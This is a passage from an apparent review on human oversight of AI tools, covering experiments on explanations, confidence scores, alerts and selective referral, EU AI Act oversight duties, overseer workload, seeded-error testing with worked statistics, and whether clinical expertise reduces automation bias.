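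Few explanations of real AI systems provide that kind of proof. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on choosing job applicants. Three of them tested explanations, on a total of 791 students. Participants decided whether each of 16 applicants met the criteria for a post, and about three quarters of the AI's advice was correct. In two experiments the explanation was a heatmap that shaded the résumé words that most influenced the AI's prediction. In the third it was a bar for each criterion, coloured green if the AI judged the criterion fully met and red if not.

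The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The last two columns combine the groups that saw AI advice with and without an explanation.

| Explanation | No advice | Advice only | Advice and explanation | When advice was correct | When advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per résumé | 70.6 | 73.7 | 74.4 | 78.4 | 61.1 |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 72.7 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 76.9 | 62.1 |
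| Bars | 72.0 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 63.0 |

Each decision was yes or no, so the last column is also the detection rate. The false override rate was about 22 or 23 percent. Explanations did not significantly change how well participants handled correct or wrong advice, and unlimited time did not make the heatmaps more useful.

The bars did affect confidence, but they seem to have removed a doubt that would have been worth acting on. Compared with people who had no advice, participants who received wrong advice without an explanation were less sure of their decisions, while those who received wrong advice with the bars were more sure.

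The maze route probably worked better because it shortened the check. A heatmap shows which words influenced the AI, but the reader still has to work out whether the applicant meets the criterion. A red bar shows the AI's verdict on one criterion, but the reader has to search a two-page résumé for evidence for or against it. The samples also differ, and neither study shows how specialists would use such explanations in their daily work. Ziadeh and Knoche report that experts in a field depend less on explanations of single outputs because they can often judge a case from the raw data.

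Explanations can also be wrong. The maze experiments used explanations that always exposed the AI's mistake, but a real system can produce a convincing explanation for a wrong answer or a poor one for a right answer. In an experiment with 136 people, *Imperfections of XAI* (2025) found that such flaws affected how much people relied on the AI and how well the person and the AI performed together.

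Explanations can also cover the system as a whole, and Ziadeh and Knoche found that experts value this kind more. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) tested instructions that explained one specific weakness of an AI system. They ran two experiments on a task with changing conditions, the second more demanding, and report that people and the AI performed better together. With such an explanation, an overseer can know where to look before an error occurs. The improvement could come from more detected errors, fewer false overrides or both. However, someone must already have found the weakness, so this approach would not have prepared the doctors for a new malfunction.

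### Confidence scores and alerts

An overseer can use confidence scores to decide which outputs to check closely. If the scores are well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 outputs with a score of 95 percent are right, and about 60 of every 100 with a score of 60 percent. The overseer can pass the first group quickly and spend the time saved on the second. In principle this should both raise the detection rate and lower the false override rate.

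Tests of showing the AI's uncertainty have been disappointing. One of Buçinca and colleagues' ordinary designs added a line with the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, and participants did no better than with the explanation alone. Raees and Papangelis list displaying uncertainty among the remedies with no effect on appropriate reliance. A low confidence score gives the overseer a reason to be suspicious, but little help in working out whether this particular output is wrong or what the right answer would be.

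Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated confidence score can lead radiologists to trust a tool too much or use it too little. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had a cruder confidence score, a single accuracy figure from earlier validation, which became badly misleading once the system began to fail.

Unlike a score, an alert interrupts the overseer's work. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, and monitoring software raises an alert for 90 percent of the wrong outputs and 5 percent of the correct ones. The software will produce 9 genuine alerts and about 50 false ones. Only about one alert in every six or seven will point to a real error, so the overseer may start to dismiss alerts unread. This is alert fatigue, one of the risks that Gaube and colleagues list for AI tools that read head scans. Once it sets in, even the genuine alerts may not help the overseer catch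 more errors.

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but lets more errors pass without a warning. Gaube and colleagues note that an AI tool's failure to flag an abnormal scan can reassure a radiologist who relies on it to sort cases, which makes errors of omission more likely. A scan may also lack a flag because it never reached the AI's server. A screen that distinguishes "checked, nothing found" from "not checked" would take little effort to add and would keep radiologists from assuming that the AI had checked such a scan.

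### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

Selective referral sends a person only the outputs with low confidence scores and lets the rest through without review. This reduces the workload and, if the scores help predict errors, raises the error rate among the cases the overseer sees.

Let $e$ be the AI's overall error rate, $r$ the share of all cases that go to the overseer, and $s$ the share of the AI's errors that are among them. The error rate that the overseer meets is then $es/r$. It is higher than $e$ whenever the referred cases contain more than their proportionate share of the errors. With a detection rate $H$ and a false override rate $F$ among the referred cases, the final error rate for yes-or-no outputs is

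$$e(1-sH) + (r-es)F.$$

The first term covers the errors that remain, including those that no person sees, and the second covers the correct outputs that the overseer changes to incorrect ones. If every case goes to the overseer, $r$ and $s$ both equal 1 and the formula becomes the one for full review.

The earlier example shows what referral can do. An overseer with a detection rate of 80 percent and a false override rate of 10 percent reviewed all 1,000 outputs of an AI that was wrong in 5 percent of cases, and raised the number of errors from 50 to 105. Suppose the overseer instead sees only the 200 outputs with the lowest confidence scores, and that these contain 30 of the 50 errors. For comparison, the last column shows the results with a useless score, which is no better than choosing 200 outputs at random. All the figures are invented.

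| | No review | Review of all 1,000 | Review of the 200 most doubtful | Review of 200 picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among the reviewed outputs | 0 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Error rate the overseer meets | – | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Errors nobody reviews | 50 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Errors the overseer corrects | 0 | 40 | 24 | 8 |
| Correct outputs the overseer spoils | 0 | 95 | 17 | 19 |
| Errors at the end | 50 | 105 | 43 | 61 |

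With an informative score, the same overseer now reduces the number of errors while doing a fifth of the work. Most of the improvement comes from correct outputs that the overseer no longer reviews and so can't make wrong. With the useless score, review still adds more errors than it removes.

The weakness of referral is that the 20 confident errors go straight through, so even a perfect overseer could not correct them. How much this matters depends on how harmful a missed error is. If the outputs are scans marked as clear, and a missed bleed is again ten times as bad as a false alarm, referral causes 277 units of harm (from 26 missed bleeds and 17 false alarms), compared with 195 for full review. In this example, full review is better whenever a missed bleed is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

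Real overseers would probably not keep the same detection rate after such a change. The rate could fall because cases in which the AI has low confidence may also be hard for people, as many of the endoscopy videos were. But overseers who meet an error in about one case in seven have more reason to stay alert than those who meet an error in one case in twenty, and they would also have five times as long to spend on each case. The net effect has to be measured.

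Referral offers little protection when a system fails but its confidence scores stay high. If the heart-sound system had kept reporting high confidence as it failed, a referral rule would have sent few or none of its errors to a doctor. Checks that don't use the AI's own score can provide some protection. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of AI tools for assessing lumps in the thyroid gland, recommends checking the quality of each image, having the AI abstain when an input is unsuitable, and providing a route to expert review.

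The review describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which twenty operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on the operator. Five patients are too few to estimate the range reliably, but the result shows that the same tool can perform very differently on the same people, so image quality deserves its own check. A rule that rejects poor images before the AI scores them could prevent some errors, and a person could look for others by reviewing a random sample of the confident outputs.

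### What the interface cannot supply

Good design can put the evidence next to the output, shorten the check and make an override easy to enter, but it has less control over whether checking is worth the overseer's effort. In one of the maze experiments, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no such effect, perhaps because most participants could not count on winning it. At work, rewards can discourage checking. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that favour quick acceptance of AI outputs, and under such a target, a screen designed to encourage careful thought is an obstacle to getting the job done.

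An interface also cannot give an overseer the authority to act on a doubt or the knowledge to recognise a heart murmur. Detecting a gradual decline in a system's accuracy is a task for systemic oversight, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to do it than a doctor treating patients under time pressure.

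## What must an organisation provide, and how can it test its oversight?

Overseers can do their job only if the organisation gives them time to check outputs, authority to act on doubts and a clear standard for what counts as an error. EU law will require competent, trained and properly supported overseers for high-risk AI systems from December 2027, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. An organisation can measure that share by planting known errors among its overseers' cases, provided it also counts the correct outputs they wrongly override. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the test may overstate how many real errors overseers catch.

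### What EU law requires

The AI Act splits responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint the article as it stood in 2024. It requires providers to enable an overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

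- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe halt.

Most of these abilities are forms of epistemic access or causal power. The list leaves out tiredness and time pressure, which a provider can do little about. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

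Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue for reading "necessary" in light of Article 14. A hospital would then have to give its radiologists whatever training and support they need to use the abilities listed there.

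Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for certain uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, which would include the tool that scores job interviews. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, which would include the tool that reads head scans.

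These dates are fixed regardless of when the Act's technical standards appear, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). High-risk systems that reach the market before the relevant date stay outside the Act unless their design later changes significantly. A separate provision covers systems that public authorities will use. A private hospital that installs a scan reader in early 2028 might therefore use it for years without a duty under Article 26 to train its overseers.

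A weaker duty already applies to all providers and deployers, whether or not their systems are high-risk. Article 4 originally required them to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed removing this obligation, but the EU's legislators kept it in a softer form. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they no longer have to achieve a particular result. A company can probably meet Article 4 by documenting a sensible training programme, without showing that any individual learned enough from it. That would not satisfy Article 26(2), which concerns the competence of the people who oversee the system.

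Having an overseer may not satisfy data protection law either. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the automated score had decisively shaped the loan decision, even if a person could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still make decisions that the GDPR treats as automated.

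### Authority, time and workload

A right to override is of little use if exercising it is too difficult or risky. Gaube and colleagues point out that interventions take effort, can delay the work and may harm an organisation's finances or reputation. A recruiter who has to justify every rejected AI recommendation to a manager, and misses a deadline by doing so, has good reason not to reject any. The organisation must also make clear who holds the authority to override. Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of a hiring system and found that two people formally held the role, so each might leave a problem to the other.

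An organisation can estimate whether its overseers have enough time. If a proper check takes two minutes and an overseer receives 400 outputs in an eight-hour shift, checking them all would take more than 13 hours. The overseer then has to skip or skim some outputs, and will choose which ones if managers don't. Workload, which the deployer controls, is one of the causes of automation bias that Laux and Ruschemeier list. An organisation can hire more overseers or send each of them fewer outputs, but it shouldn't count unread outputs as reviewed.

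In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people with grading experience, half from computer science and half from psychology, to oversee an AI system that had marked students' answers. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon realised they could not finish this way, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless.

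Shortage of time was only part of the problem. The answers looked like a stack of exams, and one participant described slipping back into old grading habits despite knowing the task was oversight. Participants found it more satisfying to choose where to look, for example at answers the AI was likely to misjudge or at students just below the pass mark. One participant who tried to prevent unfair fails enjoyed the task more than the others did. Another, who checked answers with full marks, felt bad because every correction took points from a student.

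In a second session, the participants designed paper mock-ups of a better interface. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because they did not want to grade every answer again, and one group separated finding errors from fixing them. These ideas might make the role clearer, but the study did not test whether they help people catch more errors. Letting overseers choose their own cases also has a drawback, because some participants preferred answers that were easy or fun to check, and there is no reason to expect the AI's errors to be concentrated in those answers.

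### Three months of overseeing a learning assistant

Oversight can be a poor job even when the workload is manageable. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course where 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors read anonymised conversations and commented on at least five a week, explaining how the assistant should have behaved. A researcher attended the tutors' weekly meetings, and the research team ran workshops after six and twelve weeks and gave out four questionnaires.

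The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the demands tolerable. They disliked the repetition, which one tutor called "boring" and later compared to a chore, and they did not know whether their comments made any difference. The comments changed nothing for the first two months, because the lecturer wanted to judge their quality before letting them influence the assistant, so the tutors had almost no causal power as overseers.

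In week nine, the researchers introduced new interface features. They also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions once, mainly so that it would explain less background and reveal less in its hints.

| Problem | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive reading | A filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Tutors valued the control but still found the work repetitive |
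| Little contact with other tutors | A page for sharing and discussing conversations | Tutors felt more of a sense of community |
| Little connection with students | Messages to students, who could not reply | Tutors used them mainly for corrections and still wanted real contact |
| Unclear effect of comments | One revision of the assistant, and feedback to tutors on their comments | Tutors valued both but remained unsure whether their work mattered |
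| Unclear goal | No feature supplied a standard, though tutors used some to ask for advice | Tutors noticed that their judgements conflicted and asked for common guidance |

The interface could not solve the last two problems. One tutor realised that opposite things had looked like faults in different conversations. A screen can display a standard or show where tutors disagree, but someone responsible for the course has to decide how much help the assistant should give. And no display can show the effect of comments that nobody uses.

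The study describes how the work felt to the tutors but does not report how many of the assistant's errors they caught. It had no comparison group, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new features. Their ratings did not always match what they said. They praised contact with their peers, yet all but one rated the task as equally or less sociable afterwards. Faas and colleagues suggest that the sharing page may have made the tutors more aware of what had been missing. The researchers also expect overseers to doubt their impact in other jobs where they cannot see the effects of their interventions. This seems likely wherever people review past outputs and someone else decides what to change.

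### Do oversight rules give false comfort?

An organisation chart can show both a 15-second check and an unused comment as human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that rules requiring such oversight can make matters worse. The rules assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. If people cannot, the mistakes remain, but the promise of a human check makes a flawed system look acceptable. Green proposed that institutions first be required to show that people can do what the rules expect of them.

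Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how overseers take the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. If a radiologist has ten seconds per scan and misses a bleed, the radiologist's signature is on the report, even though a manager set the quota.

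The experiments partly support Green. Doctors were less accurate with the failing heart-sound system than without it, even when they had made their own judgement first. But the evidence doesn't show that people can never oversee AI well. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than those without it, though the results did not show how many AI errors they caught. How well people oversee AI depends so much on the task and the working conditions that it makes sense to ask for evidence about each use, as Green does.

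Demanding evidence first can also do harm, because if a tool finds more cancers, some women's cancers will go unnoticed while it is delayed. And an organisation cannot show how well its staff oversee a system they have never used. A limited trial, with the old procedure still running alongside, would produce evidence at less risk than either full adoption or a ban.

One reply to Green is that oversight does not have to depend on one person. Gaube and colleagues describe layers of oversight in which part of the responsibility lies with people who watch for patterns across many cases and can change the system. This makes it harder to blame everything on the radiologist.

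Extra layers of oversight help only if they miss different errors. Suppose a radiologist and a second reviewer each miss 40 percent of the AI's errors. If their misses are independent, only 16 percent get past both. If both miss the same difficult cases, 40 percent still get through, despite the cost of the second review. Each reviewer may also check less carefully because the other is checking too.

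In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argued for designing institutions that plan for failures by overseers as well as by AI systems. In their later paper, Laux and Ruschemeier mention steps that fit this approach, such as testing people for bias before giving them the role and making teams more diverse. Laux's approach accepts much of Green's criticism and leaves the institution responsible for making oversight work. But even a carefully designed institution may not get the result it expects, so it also needs a way to check whether its oversight works.

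### Checklists, experiments and the duty of awareness

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test whether an organisation complies with the oversight rules. An auditor can use a checklist of items such as adequate training for the overseer and a stop button. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but a hospital could tick every box while its radiologists missed most of the tool's errors. Alternatively, researchers can record whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them correctly while monitoring the system for a set period. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it requires specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction. The result may not apply to another hospital, or to the same one after a software update or a change of staff.

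Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear answer. It may be better to base the decision to test on the possible harm. A checklist works well as a first filter, because a missing stop button is reason enough to fail a system without an experiment. But a perfect checklist reveals little about how many errors overseers catch, so where a missed error could kill someone, there is reason to test even if the system meets every item.

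European standards bodies are still working on the details. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. It therefore matters a great deal whether the standards require evidence of performance. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because an organisation can always claim afterwards that it was the best one possible. Small firms without compliance staff may instead avoid useful AI because they cannot tell whether they are complying.

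Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This duty is particularly hard to test because awareness is a state of mind. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will simply issue a warning. They argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely. Awareness training may or may not do that.

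On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, automation bias could serve as evidence that a provider or deployer had breached its duty. But a single bad decision rarely shows that the bias occurred. When the endoscopists agreed with a wrong AI diagnosis, they had usually been wrong without it too. A court examining one such decision from a real clinic would have no unaided diagnosis to compare it with. Recreating the conditions in an experiment would probably be too expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts, who could check time stamps, for example, to see how quickly an overseer approved outputs.

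Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider that treats a hiring system as fair if it selects women at no less than 80 percent of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system invites three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the output fails the provider's test. An overseer might still consider it fair, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. Discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's figure. If the overseer is right, accepting the output was not an error, and there is no automation bias to prove.

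The duty also falls on the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions but has less influence over other causes of automation bias, because the deployer chooses the overseers and sets their workload. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers plausibly share the duty, although Article 26 does not mention the bias. They also warn that the Act's focus on this one bias gives providers an incentive to make overseers suspicious of AI outputs, and suspicious overseers reject more correct outputs.

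### A seeded-error test, worked through

An organisation can test its oversight by placing known errors, called seeded errors, among real or practice cases and counting how many the overseers catch. Because the organisation already knows which outputs are wrong, it does not have to work out the right answers afterwards. Seeded errors can also help to train overseers.

Suppose that a hospital places 50 wrong AI readings among a radiologist's cases, and the radiologist overrides 40 of them. The measured detection rate is 80 percent, but another set of 50 errors might have given 74 or 86 percent by chance. A 95 percent confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. It comes from a method that, over many repeated tests, produces a range containing the true rate about 95 percent of the time. The Wilson interval is a version that works well with small samples. If $\hat p$ is the measured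 rate, $n$ the number of seeded errors and $k = 1.96$, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{k^2}{2n} \pm k\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{k^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{k^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p = 0.8$ and $n = 50$, this becomes

$$\frac{0.838 \pm 0.117}{1.077},$$

or about 67 to 89 percent. If the hospital requires a detection rate of at least 75 percent, it cannot tell from this test whether the radiologist meets the requirement. Catching 160 of 200 errors would narrow the interval to about 74 to 85 percent, which still would not quite settle the matter. Even a perfect score of 50 out of 50 gives an interval from 93 to 100 percent.

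The formula assumes that each seeded error is an independent trial with the same chance of detection. That assumption may fail if the hospital pools results from several people. If five radiologists see ten errors each, four of them might catch nine and the fifth only four. The total of 40 out of 50 would not show who most needs help. But ten errors are too few to judge anyone precisely, since the interval for a radiologist who catches eight runs from 49 to 94 percent.

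The test must also include correct outputs, so that the hospital can measure the false override rate. Someone must first check these outputs independently, or a radiologist who spots a real error among them would appear to have made a false override. In the next example, two overseers catch the same number of seeded errors but differ in how many of 450 correct outputs they override. The last two rows show what would happen if each performed as well in normal work as in the test, with yes-or-no outputs from an AI that is wrong in 5 percent of cases.

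| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Correct outputs overridden | 18 of 450 (4%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |
| Errors per 1,000 real cases before review | 50 | 50 |
| Errors per 1,000 real cases after review | 48 | 200 |

A hospital that counted only the seeded errors would rate A and B equally, yet B's review would quadruple the number of errors. A's review appears to reduce the number slightly, because a false override rate of 4 percent is just below the limit of about 4.2 percent for this AI and detection rate. But the Wilson interval for A's false override rate runs from about 2.5 to 6.2 percent, so the hospital cannot be sure that A's review helps.

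The verdict changes if some errors are worse than others. If the AI has marked all 1,000 scans as clear, and a missed bleed is ten times as bad as a false alarm, both overseers do more good than harm. A reduces the harm from 500 units to 138, and B reduces it to 290. The hospital should set these weights before the test, or it may be tempted to choose the ones that make its oversight look good.

The confidence intervals do not account for differences between seeded and real errors. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82 percent of easy errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of harder ones that required knowledge of the reporting rules. On a test with 40 easy errors and 10 hard ones, people like them would score about 72 percent. If four in five real errors were hard, the same people would catch only about 41 percent of the errors at work.

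Test designers may well favour easy errors, since obvious mistakes are simple to invent and nobody will dispute them. Real errors may be concentrated in cases that people also find hard, as they were in the endoscopy videos. A hospital can make its test more realistic by reusing mistakes its own tool has made on past scans, and by reporting a separate detection rate for each kind of error. The test will still leave out any kind of mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

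The test may also change how people work. Overseers will probably look harder if they keep finding errors or know that a test is under way, and in the example one output in ten was wrong, twice the AI's usual rate. Seeding one error in every 200 cases would disturb the work less, but presenting 50 errors would then take 10,000 cases. If the hospital mixes seeded errors with real patients' scans, it must also make sure that any the radiologist misses never affect treatment.

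Having an independent expert re-read a random sample of accepted outputs avoids the problem of realism, because any errors in the sample are real. But it is slow. If A reviewed 1,000 real cases, about 10 of the 922 outputs that A accepted would be wrong, so the expert would have to read more than 90 of them, on average, to find one error. Only a very large sample would contain enough errors for a precise estimate. An organisation that has the resources for both methods could use seeded errors to get a quick estimate and the sample to find out which kinds of error the seeded ones left out.

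## What must an overseer know and be able to do?

An overseer must be able to judge the case without the AI, know where the system tends to fail, read its cues, weigh their own reliability against the system's, and intervene in time. Expertise in the field helps most with judging the case. In several small experiments, experienced people followed wrong advice less often than beginners, but other studies found no difference. Experts sometimes also reject more of the correct advice. Researchers disagree about how much an expert in the field needs to know about AI.

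### Five abilities, in one emergency department

Suppose an emergency doctor has an X-ray of a patient with chest pain and wants to rule out a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. An AI tool draws a coloured box around any suspect area and gives it a score from 1 to 100. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, tested a tool like this with 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye.

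To diagnose a pneumothorax without the AI, a doctor has to spot the edge of the lung, a line that may be only a millimetre wide. Physicians in the Turkish experiment looked at each image before seeing the AI's version. They answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times when there was a small one, and in 211 of these cases (62 percent) they ordered a CT scan after the AI marked it. Every mark in the experiment was correct, so the results can't show how many false marks the physicians would have rejected. A doctor who orders a scan because of the mark, without seeing the line, has no way to tell when a mark is false.

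The doctor also has to know where this tool fails. It looks for only eight conditions, so a patient whose image looks clean may still have a different one. The experiment used only X-rays of patients standing at fixed equipment. Before relying on the tool for someone too ill to stand, the doctor needs to know whether anyone has tested it on portable X-rays taken in bed.

The score is an easy cue to misread. The tool highlights findings that score 50 or more, but unless someone has checked that the scores are well calibrated, 50 need not mean an even chance of a pneumothorax. The way an output behaves can also be a cue. In the endoscopy experiment by Roser and colleagues, an AI marking that came and went was a reason for doubt. The marking had stayed steadily on the screen in 82 percent of the cases where endoscopists switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, but in only 38 percent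 of the cases where they switched from right to wrong.

If the doctor and the tool disagree, the doctor has to decide which of them is more likely to be right. Let $h$ be the doctor's accuracy and $a$ the tool's, and suppose that the answer is yes or no, that each is equally accurate on both kinds of patient, and that they err independently. When they disagree, the probability that the doctor is right is

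$$\frac{h(1-a)}{h(1-a) + (1-h)a}.$$

A doctor who is right 85 percent of the time and disagrees with a tool that is right 96 percent of the time has about a 19 percent chance of being right. If the tool is right only 60 percent of the time on portable X-rays, the doctor's chance of being right when they disagree on one is about 79 percent. The doctor should defer to the tool in the first case but not the second, and can't tell which case applies from the tool's overall accuracy. People who are good at a task may be better at judging when to defer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of expert players in a question-answering contest, found that highly skilled players' trust in the AI was better calibrated. Their calibration gap was 8 percent, compared with 22 percent for less skilled players.

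Finally, the doctor has to act on the judgement, which is a separate ability. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* shows this in a breast-imaging simulation. When trainee radiologists saw a wrong AI estimate but still put the case in the right category of suspicion, they chose the treatment plan that fitted the AI's estimate 19 percent of the time.

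### What can be told and what takes practice

A hospital could write down some of what the doctor needs on a single page. The rest comes only with practice.

| Ability | What someone can tell the doctor | What the doctor has to practise |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the case | What the edge of a collapsed lung looks like | Finding that line among the ribs |
| Knowing where the system fails | Which conditions and types of image it covers | Noticing that tonight's patient is an exception |
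| Reading cues | What a score of 50 means | Looking again when the score and the image don't fit |
| Weighing reliability | The tool's accuracy on each type of image | Estimating one's own accuracy, which requires learning how past cases turned out |
| Intervening | How to overrule the tool and whom to call | Doing it quickly while other patients wait |

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), an EDPS TechDispatch briefing, lists what training for overseers should cover. Much of it belongs in the middle column, including the system's limits, how to take back control, and whether a false alarm or a missed problem does more harm. The briefing also uses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 to show what can happen without enough practice. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots did not recognise that the plane had stalled, and all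 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the pilots, though highly trained, had too little preparation for flying by hand in such a situation.

Some practised skill is hard to put into words. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Van Voorst, 2024) describes nurses who began to care for patients by video. From years of home visits, they knew that a pile of dirty dishes or unwashed hair can mean that a patient needs more help. They realised that they would miss such signs on camera, so they made extra calls and checks. They foresaw this problem from their experience with patients, which suggests that an overseer can learn some of a system's weak points without technical training.

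### Does expertise in the field protect?

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to each read four children's records and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four children, an AI tool underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. The table shows how many of the decisions made with the tool were correct.

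| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians still in training | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Clinicians who had completed training | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The trainees seem to have followed the tool whether it was right or wrong, while the trained clinicians did about as well either way. Leroy and colleagues conclude that expertise suppresses automation bias but can lead people to ignore good advice. The difference in pattern between the groups was statistically significant ($p = 0.031$), but the evidence about wrong advice consists of ten decisions about two children. An exact test on those ten decisions alone gives a $p$ of about 0.08. One of the two children's files also contained a stray sentence saying that the child had autism, which contradicted the tool's suggestion. When clinicians judged that child without the tool, three of four trainees were right and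 neither of the two trained clinicians was.

In the breast-imaging simulation, which has more data, 20 residents each read 15 invented cases with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Ten were in their first three years of residency and ten in their last two, and all had completed a rotation in breast radiology. The junior residents' treatment plans were correct 77 percent of the time when the estimate was right, but 45 percent when it was wrong. The senior residents' rate barely changed, from 91 to 89 percent. Their odds of following a wrong estimate were less than a tenth of the juniors' (odds ratio 0.09, 95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to about 0.3).

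The senior residents seem to have had greater sensitivity, in signal detection terms, rather than just being more stubborn. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the juniors. But the task made errors fairly easy to see. The cases described the findings in words, so nobody had to find a tumour in an image, and the wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. According to the paper, seniority alone is unlikely to be a sufficient safeguard.

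Other experiments also found that wrong AI advice misled experienced people less. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong feedback reduced students' accuracy by 9.6 percent and qualified radiographers' by 4.3 percent. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were also the least misled. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of middle-ear infections, more experienced doctors were better at both resisting bad advice and accepting good advice. An index on which values above 1 mean that the AI misleads people fell from 1.4 for medical students to 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years' experience. A second index, for keeping one's own wrong diagnosis, fell from 1.1 to 0.68.

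More often, people who resist wrong advice also reject some correct advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, novices relied too much on wrong suggestions, while experienced tutors sometimes rejected correct ones. The novices were more accurate overall, because the AI was right about 80 percent of the time. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares a professional task in dermatology with an art task for non-experts. When people had the right answer and then saw wrong advice, they kept their answer 85 percent of the time in dermatology and 67 percent in art. But when they had a wrong answer and then saw correct advice, they took the advice only 10 percent of the time in dermatology, compared with 31 percent in art. Expertise may not be the cause, because the tasks differed as well as the people. Within the art task, though, those who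 did best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right. They seem to have been more reluctant to believe the AI, rather than better at spotting its errors.

### Studies that find no difference

Roser and colleagues found no significant difference in over-reliance between four experts and 18 non-experts. Experts who had been right alone followed wrong AI advice in 5 of 18 readings (28 percent), and non-experts did so in 15 of 52 (29 percent). Experts accepted the AI's correct diagnosis in 28 percent of the readings they had got wrong alone, compared with 38 percent for non-experts.

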